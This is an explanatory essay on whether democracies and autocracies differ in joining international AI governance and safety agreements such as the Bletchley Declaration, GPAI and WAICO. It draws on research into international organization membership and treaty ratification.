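# Whether regime type predicts which states join international AI safety agreements

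## What it means for regime type to predict participation

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The participants included China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Other international bodies on AI ask more of their members. When 14 countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a forum on responsible AI, in 2020, they promised to act in line with "our shared democratic values", according to the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. A country that applies to join GPAI today must commit to the values in an AI recommendation from the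 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. It must also win the consensus of existing members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

The question is whether states with similar political systems tend to join the same AI safety agreements, and if so, why. Political scientists have asked this about international organizations in general for decades, but there are few direct studies of AI agreements, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields. The entry rules don't settle the question, because a state can profess democratic values without being a democracy. Saudi Arabia, a monarchy without multiparty elections for its rulers, joined the GPAI in February 2026, according to the OECD.

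### Regime type and its four classes

Regime type means the kind of political system a state has, above all whether its people choose their rulers in free and fair elections. One widely used measure comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It sorts countries into four classes. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these totals for the end of 2025:

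| Class | Defining features | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; courts and a legislature that constrain the executive; civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; satisfactory voting rights and freedom of expression and association | 56 | Brazil, United Kingdom, United States |
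| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little freedom of expression, association or electoral competition | 57 | India, Russia, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

"Democracy" below means either of the top two classes and "autocracy" either of the bottom two, which gives 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. A country can hold elections and still count as an autocracy, as India, a founding member of the GPAI, does. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, so it still counts as a democracy. Some of these classifications are open to dispute, and 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

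Democracies make up 49 percent of the 179 countries and territories that V-Dem classifies. If regime type had no bearing on joining, an agreement open to all of them should have a regime composition (the share of its members that are democracies) of about one half. The composition of an agreement that only some states could join, such as a convention open only to European states, should instead be compared with the share of democracies among the eligible states.

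### Safety agreements and wider arrangements

An AI safety agreement is a declaration, treaty, network or organization through which governments commit to reduce risks from AI. The Bletchley Declaration qualifies, even though it is a statement of intent and not a treaty. Its participants focused on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They were worried about deliberate misuse and loss of human control, especially misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, then develop national policies to address them, including tools for safety testing.

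In a wider AI governance arrangement, safety is one concern among several. For example, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles, one of which concerns robustness, security and safety. The others cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, and accountability. The Recommendation also gives governments advice on topics ranging from research funding to preparing workers for changes in the labour market.

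There are many arrangements of this broader sort. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a United Nations advisory body's reference to "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" and observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant ones. Mixing the two categories can mislead, because a government may join a broad body to get training for its engineers or access to computing power, without having a settled view on frontier risk. We can then infer little from its membership about whether it would accept a limit on dangerous systems.

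### Three claims that sound alike

"Regime type predicts participation" can mean at least three different things, and people slide between them easily.

The claim that regime type predicts participation can mean three things. The first is that democracies join more agreements than autocracies do. The second is that states tend to join agreements whose existing members resemble them, so democracies tend to join other democracies and autocracies tend to join other autocracies. The third is that any two states are more likely to belong to the same agreement if their political systems are alike. The second and third claims, unlike the first, describe regime affinity, a tendency of similar states to join the same arrangements.

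In an invented example, six states each decide whether to join the Northern Pact, founded by democracies, and the Southern Pact, founded by autocracies.

| State | Regime type | Joins Northern Pact? | Joins Southern Pact? | Pacts joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democracy | Yes | No | 1 |
| B | Democracy | Yes | No | 1 |
| C | Democracy | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| D | Autocracy | No | Yes | 1 |
| E | Autocracy | No | Yes | 1 |
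| F | Autocracy | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The three democracies hold four pact memberships in total, and so do the three autocracies, so the joining-rate claim is false here. There is still sorting, because all three democracies but only one autocracy joined the Northern Pact, while all three autocracies but only one democracy joined the Southern Pact. A researcher who looked only at the Northern Pact might wrongly conclude that democracies are more willing to cooperate. That error would come from the choice of agreements, and it is a real risk in a field where democracies founded many of the best-known bodies.

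Something close to this pattern turns up in real data. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs*, studied regional international organizations between 1925 and 2010 and estimated the chance that a state would join a given organization in a given year. In percentage points, their main estimates imply that

effect of being a democracy on the chance of joining = −0.34 + 1.15 × (share of members that are democracies).

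When none of an organization's members are democracies, the formula gives −0.34, so a democracy is slightly less likely to join than an autocracy. When all the members are democracies, it gives +0.81, so a democracy is more likely to join. The difference is zero when about 30 percent of the members are democracies. These numbers are small because states rarely join any particular organization in any particular year. In this data, whether democracies are more likely to join than autocracies depends on the share of existing members that are democracies.

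The evidence that democracies join more international organizations is less consistent than often assumed. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) found that more democratic states belonged to more organizations across 1816 to 2023 as a whole. Within that span, the relationship held in the 1940s and 1950s and again from the 1970s to the 1990s, but generally not before 1945, in the 1960s, or since 2000.

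The pairs claim needs the most care because it can be true even if states don't prefer to join agreements with similar states. Boehmer and Nordstrom, in a 2008 study that Fairley and colleagues review, found that the more democratic two states were, the more memberships they shared. That might reflect such a preference, or democracies might just join more agreements overall. Suppose that in the example above A, B and C had joined both pacts while D, E and F had joined neither. Every pair of democracies would then share two memberships and every other pair none. Similar states would share one membership on average and dissimilar states none, so the pairs claim would hold even though the democracies had joined the autocrats' pact as readily as their own.

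### Predicting is not causing

Regime type predicts joining if knowing a state's regime type improves one's guess about whether it joined. In the invented table, four of the six states joined the Northern Pact, so someone who knew nothing about a state would put its chance of joining at two in three. Someone who knew its regime type should put the chance at three in three for a democracy and one in three for an autocracy. These estimates are more accurate, and making them doesn't require a theory of why any state joined.

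Now suppose that A, B, C and F are rich and that D and E are poor. Every rich state joined the Northern Pact and no poor state did. Once we know a state's wealth, knowing its regime type does not help predict whether it joined. Wealth here is a confounder, a factor that affects both regime type and joining and so creates a misleading link between them. Regime type alone would still be a decent predictor of joining, but changing it would not make a state more likely to join. If D held free elections but stayed poor, there would be no reason to expect it to join.

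To rule out some other explanations, Tallberg and Vikberg compared the same state and the same organization across years, which removes any influence that stays fixed over time, such as geography. They also adjusted for defence alliances, trade and regional membership, and still found a link between regime type and joining. This is fairly strong evidence that those factors don't fully explain the link, but it isn't conclusive. A country that becomes a democracy often changes its government, foreign partners and economic plans within the same few years, and no set of controls captures all of those changes.

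On an older sceptical view, which Fairley and colleagues trace to Joanne Gowa and co-authors, democracies cooperated during the Cold War because they had common interests in that conflict, not because they were democracies. The uneven record since 1816 gives this view some support. Democracies have elections, courts and legislatures in any decade, so if these institutions alone drove states to join organizations, the relationship should not come and go. A correlation can be accurate for twenty years and then fail because the conditions that produced it have gone, and a forecaster without some idea of the cause cannot anticipate the failure.

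### Three proposed explanations

Selection is the process, by invitation or by choice, that makes members differ from non-members before an agreement has any effect. For example, existing GPAI members decide which states to admit, so the mix of regimes in GPAI depends on their decisions as well as on which states want to join.

The shared-institutions explanation is that governments with similar political systems find it easier to deal with each other. Elections, courts and legislatures can help a democratic leader make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be damaging or visible. Autocrats may instead value each other's freedom to adjust quickly. Tallberg and Vikberg take this argument from Leeds (1999).

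Governments have aligned preferences when they want the same things from an arrangement, whatever their political systems. A poor democracy and a poor autocracy might both join a body that offers cheap access to AI, while two rich democracies with competing AI industries might disagree about its rules.

### Who should be in at the start

The answer bears on whether governments designing a safety agreement should begin with democracies and admit other states later, or include their rivals from the start.

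In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between a small, cohesive club of like-minded states and a broad coalition with thin common standards. The proposed design for WAICO, a China-led body headquartered in Shanghai, took the broad approach and required only that members be sovereign states. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

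The best argument for starting with democracies is that a small group whose members trust each other's promises can agree on demanding rules, and outsiders may later decide that accepting those rules is in their interest. But strict rules among democracies do little about a dangerous system built elsewhere. China is a leading developer of AI and may be a pivotal state, one whose absence would defeat an agreement's purpose however many others join.

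If sorting carries over to AI, it would make the democracies-first route harder than it looks. Tallberg and Vikberg estimate that an autocracy's yearly chance of joining an organization is about one percentage point lower when all the members are democracies than when none are. The same difference in membership changes a democracy's chance by only about a tenth of a point, so most of the sorting comes from autocracies not entering democratic organizations. But a record of who joined doesn't show whether an autocracy chose to stay away or the members kept it out. Members could invite an autocracy they had kept out, but to attract one that did not want to join, they would have to change what the agreement offers.

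## What treaties on other subjects lead one to expect

Governments have made too few AI safety agreements to show on their own which kinds of state tend to join. But states have been joining other international bodies for two centuries. Before looking at the evidence on AI, one can use that record to estimate how likely it is that regime type predicts joining. A past result deserves more weight if the bodies it covers closely resemble AI agreements, most of which are new and not legally binding.

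### Do democracies join more?

Fairley and colleagues counted each state's full memberships in formal organizations created by binding treaty. They compared each country with itself over time, using a V-Dem index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1, and adjusted for national income, military disputes, great-power status and trends within each region. On their most cautious estimate, a country whose score rises by 0.1 ends up in about one more organization. A rise of 0.5, enough to turn a fairly closed autocracy into a democracy, would add about five, or about 7 percent of the 68 organizations the average state belonged to in 2023. Without the adjustment for time trends, the estimate is nearly three times as large, because democracy and international organizations spread over the same decades.

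They repeated the analysis for every 11-year window from 1816–1826 to 2013–2023 to find out when the link held. The two postwar periods in which it held coincide with what historians of democracy call the second and third waves of democratization. Just after the Second World War, states that became more democratic founded new organizations with other democracies. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, such states mostly joined existing organizations.

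There is no clear link since 2000, but few countries change their political system much within 11 years, so such a short window could miss a modest link. Democracies still belong to more organizations on average than autocracies, although the gap has narrowed slightly. Regime type may therefore still help predict how many organizations a state belongs to, even if a change of regime no longer changes the number.

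Earlier work gave a bolder picture. Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006), in *Democratization and International Organizations*, studied the years 1965 to 2000, and other scholars often cite them for a 20 percent rise in memberships when an autocracy becomes a democracy. What they actually estimated was a rise of nearly 20 percent in the number of organizations a state *enters in a given year*, which is a much smaller thing. The average state in their data belonged to about 49 organizations and gained 1.1 a year. They measured regime type on a scale from −10 to 10, where −7 is a common cut-off for an autocracy and 7 for a democracy. Each point on the scale added 0.012 memberships a year, so crossing from one cut-off to the other added

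14 × 0.012 ≈ 0.17 memberships a year,

or one extra membership every six years. A 20 percent rise in total memberships would have meant about ten.

Their period also falls almost entirely within the third wave of democratization, so the link they found may have since faded. They found that a state that had become democratic in the past five years gained about 0.2 more memberships a year than one whose regime had not changed, and that states joined fewer new bodies as their democracies matured. Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen later used the same data and found that democratizing states were more likely to form new organizations but no more likely to join existing ones, and that established democracies were no more likely to do either. Fewer countries are becoming democracies now than fifteen years ago, so democratization should do less to increase membership in AI agreements than it did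 for the organizations of the 1990s.

### Do states join bodies whose members resemble them?

The best evidence on this is Tallberg and Vikberg's study of regional organizations between 1925 and 2010. Each row of their data describes one state, one organization and one year in which the state could have joined. With about 240,000 such rows, they estimated

chance of joining = β₁D + β₂R + β₃(D × R) + controls + pair effect + year effect + error.

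D is 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy. R is the share of the organization's members that are democracies. Both are measured in the previous year. The pair effect limits the comparison to the same state and organization over time, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all pairs in a given year. The controls are the measures of alliances, trade and regional membership mentioned earlier.

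The interaction coefficient, β₃, measures sorting by how much the gap between democracies and autocracies grows as R goes from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.0115, about seven times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. Together with β₁ (−0.0034), it produces the percentage-point formula given earlier.

Under that formula, a country that becomes a democracy is 0.8 percentage points more likely to join an all-democratic body in a given year and 0.3 points less likely to join an all-autocratic one. Being allied with all of the members instead of none has an effect of similar size, adding about one percentage point to the likelihood of joining.

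Differences of less than a point look trivial, but a state faces the choice again every year. The simplest version of the model, which leaves out the pair and year effects, allows a rough calculation of how they build up:

| State | Existing members | Chance of joining in a year | Chance of joining within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | All democracies | 1.2% | 22% |
| Autocracy | All democracies | 0.4% | 8% |
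| Democracy | All autocracies | 0.3% | 6% |
| Autocracy | All autocracies | 0.5% | 10% |

These figures apply to a state that has no alliances, trade or regional ties with the members and whose yearly chance of joining stays constant. On this estimate, a democracy is nearly three times as likely as an autocracy to join an all-democratic organization in a given year.

Sorting appears in both versions of the model, but its source differs. In the simple version, it comes mostly from democracies, whose chance of joining rises by 0.9 points as R goes from 0 to 1, while the autocracies' chance hardly changes. In the full version, it comes mostly from autocracies. The full version handles confounders better, but the difference between the two is a reason not to be confident that the sorting comes mainly from autocracies staying out.

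States sorted themselves by regime type much more strongly during the Cold War. In that period, becoming a democracy raised a state's yearly chance of joining an all-democratic body by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 afterwards. Becoming an autocracy raised the chance of joining an all-autocratic body by 0.9 points, compared with 0.3 afterwards. Tallberg and Vikberg had expected this, reasoning that two rival powers with opposed political systems give other states two competing sets of organizations to choose from. The United States and China now lead in AI, and if their competition produces two rival camps, the Cold War figures may be a better guide to AI safety agreements than the later ones.

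Most AI agreements are informal, meaning no binding treaty underlies them, so the comparison between formal and informal organizations matters here. The interaction term is 0.0106 for formal bodies and 0.0072 for informal ones. Tallberg and Vikberg read this as a sign that states choose their partners more carefully when commitments are more binding. That is plausible, but the difference between the two numbers is smaller than its margin of error. Democracies are also estimated to be more likely to join informal bodies whatever the membership, although the difference is too small to distinguish from zero when all the members are autocracies. Of 214 informal organizations active in 2010, 53 had only democratic members and nine had only autocratic ones.

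Regime type seems to stop mattering once states have joined. The interaction term for leaving is 0.0002, effectively zero, possibly because states avoid joining bodies they would later want to leave. But a body's composition can change without anyone joining or leaving. Debre and Sommerer (2023), in *Weathering the Storm?*, followed 73 major organizations and found that seven all-democratic ones, including the EU, NATO and the OECD, ceased to be all-democratic between 2011 and 2020, mainly because some existing members had become autocracies. A researcher who coded those members by their regime in 2020 would wrongly conclude that autocracies had been joining democratic organizations.

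### What members get out of it

Some of this sorting may depend on help staying in power, a benefit that AI safety agreements don't offer. Debre (2025), in *Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy*, argues that autocrats use regional organizations for this purpose. The Gulf Cooperation Council sent troops and emergency aid to Bahrain during the 2011 protests. In 2008 the Southern African Development Community blocked the publication of independent reports on Zimbabwe's election. Debre finds that membership in the most autocratic organizations makes a regime more than six times as likely to survive. Organizations with some democratic members, as in southern Africa, can also protect autocrats, because the democracies may value non-interference or old ties between liberation movements more than democracy in neighboring countries.

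Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013) argue in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization* that new democracies join human rights bodies partly because membership limits what a government can do, which makes liberal reforms harder to undo.

An agreement to test AI models for dangerous capabilities does little to protect a government from protesters or to stop the military from cancelling an election. A broader AI governance agreement might do more, if it helped governments police the internet or committed them to protecting civil liberties. One would therefore expect regime type to predict membership better for such agreements than for those limited to safety.

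### Treaties on weapons, the environment and torture

States also sign treaties that create little or no organization, and some of these deal with dangers more like those of AI.

Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, analysed when 165 countries ratified 350 UN treaties since 1945. In a given year, a democracy was about 18 percent more likely to ratify a treaty than a non-democracy. Non-democracies took a little under eight years on average to ratify, while democracies took between 6.2 and 6.9 years, depending on whether the leader came from the left or the right. However, the data come from UN tables that omit states that neither signed nor ratified a treaty. The 18 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how fast participating states ratify, and it could understate or overstate the difference between democracies and non-democracies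 in whether they take part at all.

Security seems to matter at least as much as regime type for weapons treaties. In *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, Karlas (2023) examined three treaties on weapons such as landmines and cluster munitions. He argues that democracies are more willing to ratify them, as are states whose neighbours have ratified, while states in dangerous surroundings delay or stay out. Of 197 states that could have joined, 164 had joined the landmine ban but only 110 the ban on cluster munitions, and many of the states that had not joined owned the banned weapons. Alcañiz, who studied 201 states and twenty security treaties, argues that new democracies ratify faster because their leaders want a good international reputation as insurance against a coup. This fits the pattern for international organizations, where countries in transition account for much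 of the effect of regime type.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, is probably the closest precedent for a binding limit on dangerous AI. Studies that Karlas reviews, including one by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar in 2004, found that states allied with the United States or the Soviet Union were more likely to join. Several also found that states involved in military disputes were less likely to. The superpowers had opposed political systems, but both wanted the treaty to succeed and pressured their allies to join. The treaty therefore drew members from both camps at the height of the Cold War, when sorting by regime type was strongest in regional organizations. India and Israel, which never joined, were democracies for most of the following decades.

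In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied all 109 states eligible to join a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons. States that expected future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify. States with nuclear-related resources, and so more ability to build a bomb, were less likely to, as were states with recent military conflicts, which had more reason to want one. If AI follows this pattern, the states most able to build dangerous systems will be the hardest to recruit, whatever their regime type.

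Environmental treaties provide the clearest support for the view that democracies join more agreements. Eric Neumayer found in 2002 that democracies sign and ratify more environmental treaties than autocracies do. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer found in 2009 that democracies also make stronger political commitments on climate change, but found no clear effect of democracy on emissions. Even if democracies join AI safety agreements more often, that may therefore be weak evidence that they will do more to reduce risks.

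How demanding a treaty is also affects whether states join, but the effect varies by subject. Across 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, Spilker and Koubi found that precise obligations, strong monitoring and procedures for settling disputes deterred ratification. For disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020, Onderco and Vignoli (2025) found in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* that states were slower to join when the obligations were strong, but faster when the terms were precise and the treaty delegated tasks to a third party. A likely explanation is that a government giving up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have given it up too. *Signing Away the Bomb*, a book on the NPT, similarly argues that states were more willing to join when they had signs that the treaty was working.

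The UN Convention against Torture shows why "autocracy" can be too broad a category. James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely to join than those with one party or none, even though they tended to use torture more. He argued that the parties had enough power to extract concessions from the ruler, and that joining the convention was a small one. V-Dem's distinction between electoral and closed autocracies is roughly the same. If electoral autocracies readily sign AI declarations and closed ones do not, an average for all autocracies will not describe either group well.

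### What carries over to AI declarations

Nearly all the evidence that democracies join more comes from formal organizations and ratified treaties. Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, point out that the standard data count only bodies with a legally binding founding agreement, so the Bletchley Declaration would not appear in the data. The gap in ratification speed applies especially poorly to such declarations, because a minister can endorse one at a summit without waiting years for a legislature.

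The sorting results apply only partly to AI agreements. Tallberg and Vikberg estimate joining only for regional bodies and the states in their region, whereas AI agreements usually span several continents, and organizations that do so tend to have more mixed memberships. Tallberg and Vikberg's equation also uses the previous year's members, so it can describe a state deciding whether to enter the GPAI, which has admitted members over several years. It doesn't fit the Bletchley Declaration, because the 28 countries issued it together and had no earlier members to resemble, and much depended on whom the hosts invited.

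A safety agreement's narrow purpose should further weaken the link between regime type and joining. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found that the mix of regimes in an organization is related to its rules in general-purpose organizations but not in task-specific ones. They argue that democracies and autocracies want more similar things from task-specific organizations. Their evidence is about design rather than joining, but a government that can accept an organization's rules has less reason to stay out.

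Vreeland's result probably applies best to AI agreements. A declaration requires even less of a government than the torture convention does, so a government may sign to please an ally, attract investment or get a seat at later talks, without planning to change anything. Many autocracies will therefore probably sign broad declarations. The findings on nuclear weapons have little bearing on such declarations, but they would become the most relevant if governments negotiated a binding limit on what states may build.

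### A prior for each claim

The table gives starting probabilities for AI safety agreements taken together. The first column of numbers is for simple counts among eligible states, and the second is for a comparison of states with similar wealth, alliances and regions. All the probabilities are judgements and could reasonably be ten or fifteen points higher or lower.

| Claim | True in simple counts | Still true after adjustment |
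|---|---|---|
| Democracies join more agreements than autocracies | 70% | 40% |
| States tend to join agreements whose members resemble them | 75% | 60% |
| Two states with similar regimes share more memberships | 85% | 65% |

There is a 70 percent chance that a simple count will show democracies joining AI safety agreements more often than other states, because democracies still hold more memberships overall and ratify treaties faster. The chance that an adjusted comparison will show the same is below one half, because the link between democracy and joining treaties has been hard to find since 2000. Any gap is likely to be modest, and the 18 percent difference in ratification is a fair guess at its size.

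The claim about resemblance has better support, from a design that rules out more confounders. But the threefold gap for all-democratic regional bodies is probably too large for AI. A gap of about one-and-a-half-fold seems more likely for an AI body whose members are all democracies, with little or no gap for one with broad membership.

The claim about pairs is the most likely to be true because so little is needed to make it true. Suppose each democracy joins an agreement with probability p and each autocracy with probability q, and that none of them cares who else is in it. Two democracies then both join with probability p², two autocracies with probability q², and a mixed pair with probability pq. If there are as many democracies as autocracies, similar pairs exceed mixed pairs on average by

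(p² + q²)/2 − pq = (p − q)²/2,

which is positive whenever p and q differ, even if it is the autocracies that join more. With p at 60 percent and q at 40 percent, similar pairs share the agreement 26 percent of the time and mixed pairs 24 percent. A difference of that size is no evidence that states prefer their own kind. Only a gap well above what the two joining rates produce by themselves would be.

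## Choosing the AI agreements and the acts that count as joining

Anyone who wants to test those starting probabilities needs a list of AI agreements, and the choice of list can settle the result before the counting starts. Imagine two kinds of body. A gated one asks for democratic values and has 30 democracies and 3 autocracies as members. An open one takes anybody and has 15 democracies and 25 autocracies. If all of V-Dem's 87 democracies and 92 autocracies count as eligible, a list with four gated bodies and one open one gives

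democracies: (4 × 30 + 15) / 87 ≈ 1.55 memberships each,

autocracies: (4 × 3 + 25) / 92 ≈ 0.40 memberships each.

Democracies appear almost four times as keen to join. If the sample instead has one body with restricted membership and four open ones, the figures become 1.03 for democracies and 1.12 for autocracies, even though no government has behaved differently.

Including every agreement would not solve this problem, because even a complete list would partly reflect which governments tend to found AI governance bodies. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg catalogued more than a hundred such bodies and found them concentrated in Europe. It is safer to choose the agreements before looking at who joined, report the result for each one separately, and check whether dropping any one of them changes the answer.

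### Four summits

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first of four summit texts. None of them is legally binding, and the host governments decided whom to invite.

South Korea and the UK held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it produced two texts with different supporters. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which listed innovation and inclusiveness alongside safety as goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU backed a longer statement, in which they agreed to work out when a frontier model's risks would become severe without mitigation. Which states count as having joined at Seoul therefore depends on the text used. The leaders' text gives a small group, mostly rich partners of the United States, while the ministers' text adds countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

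France and India chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries and organizations endorsed its statement, which was mainly about access to AI, jobs and energy use and had little on frontier risk. The United States and the UK attended the summit but did not endorse the statement. India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where about 90 countries and organizations, including the United States, the UK and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. Secure and trustworthy AI was one of the declaration's seven themes.

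The summit texts gained supporters as their safety content decreased. If autocracies are more common among the later supporters, that could mean autocracies have become more supportive of AI safety, or only that the later texts had less safety content to agree to.

### Bodies with standing members

In November 2024 the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models. It began with ten members, including the EU, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network imposes no legally binding obligations, but to join, a country needs a public body that can do this work, which excludes most countries regardless of regime type.

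The OECD's recommendation on AI is also non-binding, and states outside the OECD can adhere to it. It had 47 adherents, including the EU, when the OECD revised it in May 2024. The GPAI had 44 members when it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. New GPAI members have to commit to the values in the recommendation, so the two membership lists largely record the same decision, and a study that treats them as independent counts that decision twice.

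The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in 2023. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct, written by the G7 and the EU, for organizations that develop advanced AI. The code covers practices including testing models for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents, so governments that support it are endorsing duties that fall on companies. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that back the process. As at Seoul, a researcher has to choose whether to count only the core group as having joined or to include the much larger group of supporters.

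### The European convention and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, those 46 states negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-members, including the United States and the Vatican. The treaty covers the whole life cycle of AI systems and requires its parties to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions. It is mainly about rights, though several of its duties, such as oversight and risk management, would also help with safety.

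Non-European countries can join the convention, but for now only the 57 states that took part in the negotiations can sign it. Any other state has to wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every party. In the preamble, the Council of Europe (2024) describes extending cooperation to other states that share its values. China was not among the 57, so its absence from the list of signatories isn't evidence of whether it would have signed.

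More than a dozen states and the EU have signed the convention, which needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe. The EU's signature also stands for 27 states, so counting it as one member understates how many countries the convention would reach, while counting it as 27 treats one collective decision as 27 separate ones. The least bad option is to count the EU once when asking who chose to join and to list its member states when asking whom an agreement covers.

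In the United Nations record on AI, states differ only in their co-sponsorships and recorded votes, so only these can be used to test whether regime type matters. Membership can't be used, because all 193 member states belong to anything the General Assembly creates. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. An American one on safe and trustworthy systems had more than 120 co-sponsors, and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build capacity had more than 140. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN General Assembly, 2025, resolution 79/325). No state joins the panel, because its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, but the Assembly held a recorded vote on their appointment in February 2026 and approved the list by 117 to 2.

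### Two newer groups, one Chinese and one American

WAICO is China's closest equivalent to the GPAI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The founding agreement kept the original proposal's open entry rule, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's priorities are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's role.

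After its 29 original signatories, eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37. On 9 November, the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, put the number of founding members at 38 but did not name the newest one, according to 曹 and 孙's Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The higher total is probably right, since the host government is also the depositary, which keeps the official record of signatures, but a state-by-state count can include only the 37 named states.

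The agreement's legal status is less clear. China was the first to ratify it, in early November, and Russia accepted it by government decree later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian business news report, gives 26 November as the day both the decree and the agreement took effect, but the agreement's date may have been confused with the decree's.

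Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel launched it in December 2025, according to VOA, the US international broadcaster. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India and two Gulf monarchies, signed its San Francisco Declaration. They promised to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains depend on. The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by objecting to closed, exclusive groupings and to dividing countries along ideological lines.

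### How Guey and colleagues coded the field

Guey and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to put these arrangements on one scale, in a paper dated June 2026, a month before WAICO's founding. They coded fifteen instruments and institutions from public documents. These include nearly everything above except the Paris and New Delhi texts and Pax Silica, and add others such as the EU's AI Act, the African Union's AI strategy and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies.

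They recorded what each one requires for entry: shared values, capability, being in a region, or only being a sovereign state. Their results also use a fifth label, "club", for Bletchley, Seoul and the BRICS statement. They then scored each founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

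The index can run from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2, the Bletchley Declaration −1, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, and WAICO +2.

The main finding is that the bodies that screen members by shared values are also the ones that stress rights and safety. The four with a values test (the GPAI, the safety institute network, the Hiroshima process and the European convention) average −1.25 on the index, while the four open to every state average about +1.1. Two of the open four are Chinese initiatives, and the other two, from the UN and its cultural agency UNESCO, average only +0.5. Without the Chinese initiatives, the contrast remains but is smaller, and the open group has only two cases.

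Part of the pattern may also come from the method. If a founding statement describes its members as a community committed to human rights and democracy, that one phrase can lead coders both to record a values test for entry and to give the body a high score for rights. Some of the entry codes are also debatable. The safety institute network could just as well be coded as screening for capability, because members need somebody to do the testing, and Singapore, an electoral autocracy, was a founding member. The paper includes all the scores so that others can challenge them, but it does not measure how often independent coders would agree.

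A more basic problem with using the index to pick out safety agreements is that it adds safety and rights together. A text wholly about preventing AI disasters and a text wholly about privacy would both score −1. A text that gave full weight to both safety and development would score 0, the same as a text that mentioned neither. The index describes the political differences between these bodies reasonably well, but it can't show which of them are about safety.

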